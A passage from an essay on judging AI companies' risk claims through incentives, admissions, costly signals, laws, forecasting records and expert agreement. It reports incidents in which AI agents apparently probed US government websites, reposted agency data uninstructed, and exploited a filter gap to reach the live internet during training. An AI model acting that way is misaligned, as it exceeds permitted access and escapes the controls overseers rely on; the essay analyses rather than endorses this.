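The third reply is that warnings are bad for business, because they invite regulation and make people dislike AI. The companies' own conduct weakens this defence. ControlAI sets public warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, alongside the company's lobbying against safety rules in California. A company risks less by issuing a warning if it can also fight the rules that might follow. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He blamed decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. If he is right, his warnings have lost Anthropic less goodwill than his defenders suppose.

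But the lobbying also counts against premise 4. A company that wanted fear to produce strict rules, and so to shut out smaller rivals, would be unlikely to lobby against them. (It might object to one bill and want another, and ControlAI, which campaigns for strict rules, has no reason to dwell on that.)

The argument that fear sells therefore justifies much more skepticism about claims that a model is very good at something customers want, including finding security flaws, but it doesn't justify ignoring those claims. It justifies only slightly more skepticism about claims involving biological weapons or failures of control.

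### Reassurance before a release

What a company stands to gain or lose depends on what it is claiming, so people who are suspicious of its alarming claims make a mistake when they accept its reassuring ones without question.

A company generally wants people to believe that its model scores well on tests and can do difficult things. Its interest in claims about uplift is mixed, since evidence that a model makes scientists much more productive helps sell subscriptions, but evidence that it does the same for terrorists does not. When a company says that the overall risk is low, or that a model is safe enough to release, its interest is entirely in reassuring people. It has already paid for the model and earns nothing from the public until the release, and a finding that the model has crossed a capability threshold would mean more safeguards, more delay, or both.

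For this reason, a company's statement that a model falls below a threshold deserves the skepticism that people usually reserve for alarming claims. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its higher biology threshold but admitted that the decision was less clear than earlier ones. The strength of such a statement as evidence depends on how often a company in that position would reach the same verdict about a model that belonged above the threshold, which could be quite often in a close case.

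The two leading labs gave different accounts of their safeguards in August 2026. OpenAI had just announced that it had paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman described his company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may have been right, but its statement gave it a reason to carry on as usual, while Altman's gave OpenAI's customers and regulators a reason to worry. A novice with no other evidence should therefore give Altman's statement more weight.

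When a company says "we cannot rule it out", that is only modest evidence that its model is dangerous. It is somewhat better evidence that the company isn't hiding bad news, because the statement commits it to expensive precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down as a result.

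### Everyone else has interests too

Evaluators, governments, security companies and critics also gain or lose by what they say. Outside evaluators such as METR need the labs' permission to study unreleased models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with them. They also benefit from finding something dramatic. In September 2026 the evaluator Transluce said that AI agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Transluce had a reason to announce such an attack and OpenAI had a reason not to confirm it, so neither the accusation nor the lack of confirmation should change a reader's view much.

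Governments can benefit from either public fear or public calm about AI. An agency that protects computer networks may get a bigger budget if people are afraid, while an agency whose systems AI agents have just accessed uninvited would prefer people to stay calm. OpenAI's agents had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere without instructions to do so. Condon reports that a spokesperson for the commission said the agents had accessed nothing confidential. OpenAI had the same reason to want this to be true, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests conflicted. President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, told reporters that people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He has promised not to slow AI development, so he has an obvious interest in there being no need to.

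Security vendors can profit from raising alarm or from playing it down. Aisle, the security company that said smaller models could do much of the same work as Anthropic's model, stands to lose if that model really is far more capable than the rest. Critics have interests too. LeCun has left Meta to build a company around a different approach from the one behind Claude and ChatGPT. Campaigners' work depends on there being a danger, and people who write books about the end of the world gain from selling them.

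Goldman says that a difference in interests is legitimate evidence when it is large enough to matter. If everyone in a dispute has something to gain, their interests may not help a novice choose between them. He also warns about a harder case, in which a whole research community shares a bias. Researchers who compete for money and recognition may exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and a novice will have trouble noticing because all the experts within reach do the same. People who build AI for a living are obvious candidates for a shared bias, and so are people who study its dangers, most of whom chose the work because they were already worried.

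### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that the speaker would be better off not making. American courts sometimes admit a secondhand report of such a statement when they would exclude other hearsay, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

These statements can be very informative even though they are rare, because their strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a company is to make them when they are true than when they are false. Suppose a company would publicly admit that its safeguards had failed only 20 percent of the time when they had, and 1 percent of the time when they had not. The ratio is 20, so a reader who thought there was a one in five chance of a failure should raise that estimate to about 83 percent on hearing the admission.

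OpenAI made several admissions of this kind in 2026. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training runs in which models used tools. In September, after an agent got onto the open internet, the company wrote that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

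There are two reasons to be cautious about admissions. First, an admission isn't really against the speaker's interest if the news was about to come out anyway. The attack that led to OpenAI's first pause, in July, hit another company, the AI startup Hugging Face, which could have talked about it. Once other people know about a failure, it is usually better to confess than to be exposed, so the confession shows less about the speaker's honesty. Second, an admission is good evidence only for the part that embarrasses the speaker. A reader should believe "Our network filter had a hole in it", but "Our model was clever enough to find the hole" is closer to a boast and should be treated as skeptically as one, even when both claims come in the same sentence.

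### Cheap talk and OpenAI's pause

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells the driver that the exit is coming up. It is least informative when the speaker wants to be believed regardless of the truth. A costly signal is an act or statement that would leave the speaker much worse off if the claim were false. In the classic analysis, published in 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed that employers can use a degree to identify able people, even if students learn nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one.

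An act is a good signal only if the speaker loses more by it when the claim is false, a condition people often overlook. An expensive advertising campaign doesn't meet it, because the campaign costs the same whether the product is good or bad. In December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI warned of weaknesses in an older kind of encryption, they decided to move up their own switch to a newer kind. That effort would have been wasted if there were no weaknesses.

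OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 is the best-known attempt at a costly signal by an AI company. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web. According to IANS, it found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and later stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the filter was repaired and tested the system again. Condon reports that news of the pause came on September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the whole pause from September 20 to October 1.

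If the gap had been trivial, stopping would have wasted days of work on the company's most valuable project while its competitors kept going. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. When OpenAI wrote about its earlier two-week pause in one kind of training that summer, it said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It also said that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

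But the signal is weaker than it looks. Nobody outside OpenAI could see the training stop, so the public had only the company's word that it had paused. The main protection against a false statement is that hundreds of employees would have known. The public also has only OpenAI's word for how much it lost by pausing, and the company mentioned that loss while proposing rules that would make its rivals pause at the same points.

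OpenAI may also have given up less than usual by pausing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that Altman had discussed a coordinated slowdown with staff. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause might let a company in that position use some of its idle training machines to serve customers. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and a pause was a way to show that it was doing something. Axios wrote after the August announcement that the labs were slowing or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

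The pause is fairly good evidence that people at OpenAI thought the gap was serious. An 11-day pause seems roughly 3 or 4 times as likely if the problem alarmed staff as it would be if the company were acting only for appearances. The pause is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's models are dangerous to the public. A fairly ordinary agent could stumble on a hole in a filter, and a careful company would stop to fix it whether or not the agent was dangerous.

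### Is holding a model back just publicity?

Sceptics raise the same doubt about delayed releases. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, some people thought it was giving up a lot of money for safety, while others thought the product wasn't ready and a share sale was coming. People couldn't be disappointed by a model they couldn't use, and Anthropic got free publicity when one of the most widely read columnists in America warned his readers about it. OpenAI had drawn similar suspicion in 2019, when it held back a much weaker model called GPT-2.

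The sceptics are right that a short delay doesn't distinguish well between these explanations. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in under three months. It could have needed that time to build safeguards, to finish the product or to find enough computers to run it. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's Astra, which the company said on August 7 it was slowing down. By September 11 Astra was out, and demand for it was contributing to the shortage that led OpenAI to close its Pro plan to new subscribers.

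Withholding a model is still some evidence that it is dangerous. A company can want publicity and also be cautious, and one that had built something dangerous would get press coverage too. The sceptic's explanation lowers the likelihood ratio, but not to 1, because companies with unfinished products usually announce them with a release date rather than a warning.

A reader can learn more from what the company does after the publicity has faded. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable and its application process for Claude Mythos still annoy paying customers but no longer make headlines. If Anthropic thought the danger was imaginary, it would have good reason to drop them quietly. In August it loosened the biology filters but kept them, which fits a company that wants to annoy customers less but still thinks some restrictions are justified. These measures are better evidence of what Anthropic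 believes than the original delay was, though they could also reflect fear of lawsuits or a sincere overestimate of the risk.

### Penalties for false statements

A legal penalty for false statements can make a claim more credible, because the speaker then risks more by making a false statement than a true one. How much more depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that somebody will discover the falsehood and enforce the penalty.

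California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Those with revenues above $500 million a year must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own published safety policies. As worded, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

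The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it covers lies and recklessness but doesn't cover most sincere bias. An analysis for the California Assembly records that legislators added this exemption late and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It counts cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A company that exaggerated how much its model helps a human hacker might therefore not be making a statement about catastrophic risk under the law.

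The penalty is small. *California § 22757.15* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and applies only to the larger developers. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue limit, and far less for the leading labs. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fine, since an employee who knows a statement is false is the person most likely to expose it.

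A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer. This is a fair worry, but larger developers still have to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. For models that a company uses only internally, it sends the summaries to a state office in confidence, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them, so SB 53 helps the public least with the models people can't try for themselves.

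The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, among other things. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that could mean $300 million. But this rule applies to what a company tells the regulator, which the public will often never see. The two laws do overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the European one. A company that writes one account of its risks for both audiences has more to lose by slanting it.

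Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and under the US Securities Act of 1933 buyers can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This should make a reader more willing to believe specific facts in a prospectus, such as a statement that the company carried out a certain test. It shouldn't make the warnings more believable, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing everything that could conceivably go wrong. A prospectus would probably mention catastrophic misuse whether the company's lawyers thought the chance was one in ten or one in a million.

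## Track records

A reader who can't work out a company's motives can still check how its earlier claims turned out. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence a novice can get. The reader only has to wait to see who was right, as with Goldman's example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe. A car repair can be checked sooner, since a driver who doesn't know which part to replace can still tell whether the car starts afterwards.

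Luck rarely explains a success when there were many ways to be wrong. Goldman points out that a doctor who finds a medicine that works has picked it from tens of thousands. Someone who gets a yes-or-no question right has shown much less, since guessing would be right half the time. An expert's good record also lends some credibility to the people they have trained or recommend.

Goldman admits that novices often can't get these records. A juror, for example, can't investigate how often each expert witness has been right. Readers of AI news have better access because people in the field often make predictions and others score them.

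### What makes a record usable

A record is usable if the speaker made the predictions in advance, gave dates, and was specific enough that a critic and a supporter would agree on the outcome. Somebody also has to count all the predictions, including the misses.

Many well-known predictions fail this test. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes one by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk: "Humanity has got about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. The prediction has a rough date, but it is hard to imagine evidence that both Aguirre and an opponent would accept as proof that it was wrong.

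The annual State of AI Report does better. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The count is complete, but a hit rate of 48 percent means little unless we know how hard the predictions were, because a forecaster can score well by predicting only near-certain events.

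A track record is easier to judge when predictions include probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Five were given about an 80 percent chance, and five, on harder tasks, about 20 percent. Someone who gives each of five tasks an 80 percent chance should expect about one to fail.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all $n$ questions:

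$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability and $o_i$ is the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and a person who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. A forecaster who says 90 percent and is wrong gets 0.81 for that question.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that closed around the start of 2025, in which 421 people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during the year. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50 percent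 each time would have scored.

The median answer to a fourth question, about persuasion, was 40 percent. Nobody can score it because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. If the outcome had been no, the crowd's score would have improved to 0.23, better than a coin flip's. A company that defines the categories can therefore change other people's track records as well as its own.

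### How little a short record proves

Suppose a forecaster has got 8 out of 10 predictions right. A reader wants to know whether this person is right 80 percent of the time in the long run, or only 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.6^8 \times 0.4^2} \approx 2.5$$

A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the forecaster is the better one at about 71 percent. That is a modest change for a record most people would find impressive. With 80 correct predictions out of 100, the ratio would be over 9,000.

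Luck is harder to rule out when many people are forecasting. If 421 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 23 of them would get at least eight right, and those 23 would be the most likely to publicize their methods.

Both calculations also assume that the predictions succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true in AI. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that models would improve quickly at mathematics, programming, hacking and using a computer was making something closer to one prediction than four, because a single cause, such as a new training method, could make them all come true. Most of the records below cover the same two years of unusually fast progress, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

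### Who forecast AI progress well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

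Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium problems, seven math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

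Todd simply checks whether the outcome was higher or lower than each group's median forecast. This shows which way people erred but, unlike a Brier score, doesn't show whether they were overconfident. Todd also has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. To his credit, he publishes his own misses, including the 7 percent chance he gave to AI making that sort of breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027.

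"Almost everyone" is also a slight exaggeration. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters overestimated scores on one programming test and underestimated them on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62 percent and models scored 82. Some had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores to escape scrutiny. People who think companies benefit from fear would have expected them to publish high scores, and would have been closer in this case.

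Three-quarters of those 421 people thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that very advanced AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their record over that year suggests they are fairly sober judges of what models will be able to do in the next 12 months, although critics often accuse people with such views of believing any hype about AI.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on elections and wars, so Todd's finding about them is less surprising than it might seem. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions ranged from renewable energy to nuclear weapons. A record in one field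 is some evidence of good judgment in another, but specialists seem to have had an advantage on AI.

The tournament also shows the limits of track records. Only 38 of its 172 questions had answers by then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The questions that matter most, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, will be the last to be answered.

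### AISI's revised estimates

Government evaluators have a record too. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. For hacking, AISI measured the length of the tasks that models could reliably finish by themselves, based on how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it shortened its doubling estimate for hacking to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost six-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had beaten both trends.

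By the standards above, this is a weak forecasting record. AISI made the February estimate internally and published it only in May, together with the results that had overtaken it. It also warns that its curve describes the past and "is not a future prediction". The latest measurements are also uncertain, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't show how much more it could do.

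If AISI habitually exaggerated, we would expect its public figures to look too high a few months later, but this one looked too low. An agency that wants a bigger budget might want to announce an acceleration, but other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, a firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals. This episode is a reason to give AISI's next estimate somewhat more credit, and to expect it to be out of date soon.

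### Lab leaders and sceptics by the same rule

People tend to score their opponents' predictions more strictly than their friends'. It is fairer to read every prediction by its plain meaning, wait until its deadline before counting it as wrong, and give no partial credit.

Lab leaders do badly under this rule. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on an anonymous and rather hostile website, says that when the time was up, this became a claim about code at Anthropic. The original prediction counts as a miss. Elon Musk has missed several times, having predicted human-level AI "within the next year" for several years running. Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs isn't due yet.

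Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives him 4 out of 10, citing a survey in which 74 percent of companies were still struggling to get AI beyond trials. Strictly speaking, though, his prediction can't be scored, because a statement that something *may* happen isn't false if it doesn't happen.

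Sceptics have been wrong too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast the kind of breakthrough in mathematics that arrived about a year later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a much better record and a much better method. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, many about self-driving cars, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Fourteen had come true by the fifth year, and he thought he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

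Lab leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early, while Marcus badly underestimated what AI could do. Brooks did well on the different question of how long a technology takes to work reliably on real streets. A reader might reasonably add up to a year to a lab leader's dates and give little weight to a sceptic who says a technical feat is out of reach. But these are a few famous predictions, mostly picked by people who wanted to make a point, and a full count could look different.

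Intelligibberish and Todd also reach opposite verdicts on the same leaders. Intelligibberish treats a missed deadline as a failure, while Todd asks how late the event was and so counts a prediction that comes true after a year instead of six months as nearly a success. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that track records can settle disputes for novices, because the two sides will often disagree about the record too. A reader can avoid some of this problem by deciding how to score a prediction before knowing the result. For example, Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that probes models for dangerous abilities, said in May 2026 that Mythos would probably look "quite dumb" beside other new models within a year (quoted in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). A reader who wants to check that prediction later could write down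 now what "quite dumb" would mean.

These predictions are about what AI will do in future, but a company that announces a dangerous capability is usually describing a model it already has, so they aren't quite what the reader of a warning needs. Few announcements about existing models are old enough to check. The most famous of these is from 2019.

### What happened with GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word of a text and could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and said it would publish only a much smaller version. The company listed fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing as possible misuses. It also admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and that, even on familiar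 topics, only about half its samples were reasonable.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember OpenAI using.

A day later, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language were mostly unimpressed. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to get media attention. The digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

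OpenAI then released the model in stages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The version it released in February had about 8 percent as many. It released a version with about 350 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It published the full model on November 5.

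With that last release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but nobody had caught any extremists doing so. In a Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had helped select the GPT-2 text.

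OpenAI was right that its model could produce convincing fakes and that others could copy it. By November, there was no visible sign of the misuse it had worried about. OpenAI had never predicted a catastrophe, so the absence of one doesn't show that it was wrong.

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, uses the GPT-2 case to criticize Anthropic. He describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" and points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement, later moved to Anthropic. A record can fairly follow people from one company to another, but this is only one earlier case, and its results were mixed. It gives readers some reason to doubt that these people's warnings will come true on a large scale, but hardly any reason to doubt their claims about what their model can do. The evidence behind the two warnings also differed. As The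 Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes, Anthropic could point to thousands of software flaws, whereas OpenAI had mainly offered text samples and a list of things that might go wrong.

### When a warning works

Marcus wrote two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and his first piece of evidence was that "the world has not ended". This is a weak argument, because Anthropic had restricted the model and given defenders time to repair their software. If a warning leads people to take precautions that work, it will look false. Programmers, for example, spent years fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000. Hardly anything broke that January, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was necessary.

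An example with invented numbers shows how much a quiet period should count. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of leading to a major attack within two months if anyone can use it, but only a 10 percent chance if the company restricts access, and a harmless model never leads to one. A reader starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. After two months without a major attack, the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous should fall from 50 percent to 33 percent if anyone could use it, but only to 47 percent if access was restricted.

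This also gives people who issue warnings an excuse. If no disaster happens, they can say the precautions prevented it, so they never have to admit they were wrong. To test a warning, readers can check the parts that precautions don't affect, such as whether the software flaws existed, or wait until the precautions end. OpenAI could no longer use this excuse after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2, and no disaster followed. Anthropic still can, because the Mythos-class model it released to the public in June came with safeguards against hacking.

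### Right about the model, wrong about the harm

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits he was wrong about the jobs. AI has made radiologists more productive without replacing them. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about what neural networks would learn to do, but he still misjudged how hospitals would use them.

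The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey predicted most test scores well, but they were less accurate about AI's wider effects. They expected about 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. They also expected the leading labs to earn about half of what those labs actually earned. The trial in which AI gave novices little help in a biology laboratory is another reason not to infer real-world consequences directly from test scores.

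If a company's past descriptions of what its models could do have held up, a reader can put more trust in its next one. That record has little bearing on a claim that criminals will use the model to cause a blackout, because that depends on what criminals and power companies do. AISI draws this distinction when it says that its measurements don't show how models would fare against defended, real-world systems.

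### Following whoever has the best record

A community that follows its best forecasters can end up worse informed, even with perfect records. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer simulation of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads.

Each simulated scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates a set of beliefs about it, though some do so more carelessly than others. Before each toss, every scientist predicts the result. Everyone can see how accurate everyone else's predictions have been, measured by a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. In one version of the simulation, the scientists rely only on their own tosses, while in the other they also shift their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. The most selective listen only to the top 5 percent, and the least selective to the top half.

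Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the second group did worse, even though its weaker scientists could learn from the stronger ones. Its beliefs were less accurate on average, and a scientist's influence was a less reliable sign of accuracy.

In the first few rounds, a good record is mostly luck. The lucky scientists attract followers, who adopt their mistakes. Later the records would be long enough to show who is good, but by then everyone believes nearly the same thing. If one scientist thinks the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and another thinks 72, no practical number of tosses will show which of them is better.

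Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved a little when half of the scientists chose whom to listen to at random, and a lot when everyone waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Waiting that long is often impractical, as Huang concedes, because many fields don't produce 50 clear results while a decision is pending.

The simulation leaves out a lot, and a similar model by Bruner and Holman produces a much better outcome, partly because its scientists learn whom to trust more slowly. The simulation also describes scientists who influence each other, whereas a novice who only watches doesn't spoil the evidence for anyone. But novices usually choose experts by reputation, and Huang's result suggests that a reputation can come from early luck. Since 2025, people who predicted fast progress in AI have gained a lot of influence. Some of them understood something others missed, and some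 would have predicted fast progress in any year. To tell them apart, a reader would need forecasts they made before they became famous, including some from years when progress was slow.

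## When agreement among experts adds evidence

Few people in AI have a track record long enough to settle an argument, so readers often go by how many experts hold each view. If ten experts call a model dangerous and two call it harmless, how much weight the majority deserves depends heavily on how the ten came to agree.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling a thousand followers.

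### Why an echo adds nothing

Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio. Let $X$ stand for one expert asserting a claim $H$, and $Y$ for another expert asserting it too. The chance that both assert it is the chance that one does, multiplied by the chance that the other then agrees. This holds whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for the two assertions together splits into two parts:

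$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures the evidence the newcomer adds. It compares how often the newcomer agrees with the original expert when that expert is right with how often they agree when the expert is wrong. A guru's follower always agrees, so the fraction is 1 and the follower adds no evidence.

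A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Disagreeing now and then isn't enough. Goldman calls someone a non-discriminating reflector if they are just as likely to go along with another expert's mistakes as with that expert's correct claims. For example, a technology newsletter might repeat the 40 percent of a lab's announcements that have the best pictures. If picture quality is unrelated to accuracy, the newsletter has a 40 percent chance of repeating a claim whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of those chances is 1, so the newsletter's agreement adds no evidence.

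Suppose a lab says its new model can break into well-defended networks. A reader starts by giving this a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The lab would make this claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the reader's estimate rises to 43 percent. The table gives invented figures for three people who might then agree with the lab.

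| Who agrees with the lab | Chance of agreeing if the lab is right | Chance of agreeing if the lab is wrong | Factor | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commentator who repeats whatever the lab says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 43% |
| An evaluator who reads the lab's own test records | 90% | 45% | 2 | 60% |
| The same evaluator, after testing the model separately | 90% | 10% | 9 | 87% |

The evaluator is equally competent in both cases, but if flawed records have misled the lab, they will often mislead an evaluator who relies on them too. A separate test can also contradict the lab's claim. If the evaluator tested the model and said it couldn't break in, the reader's estimate would fall from 43 percent to about 8 percent.

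The evaluator's separate test is conditionally independent of the lab's, which means that only the truth links the two verdicts. They will still tend to agree. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must reach the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, so frequent agreement is not a sign of copying.

According to Goldman, an expert can be at least partly independent by running a separate experiment, or by testing a colleague's reasons against objections the colleague missed and finding that the objections fail. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He also thought that a small group could outweigh a large one if its members were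 more reliable and more independent. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

### When a follower's trust counts

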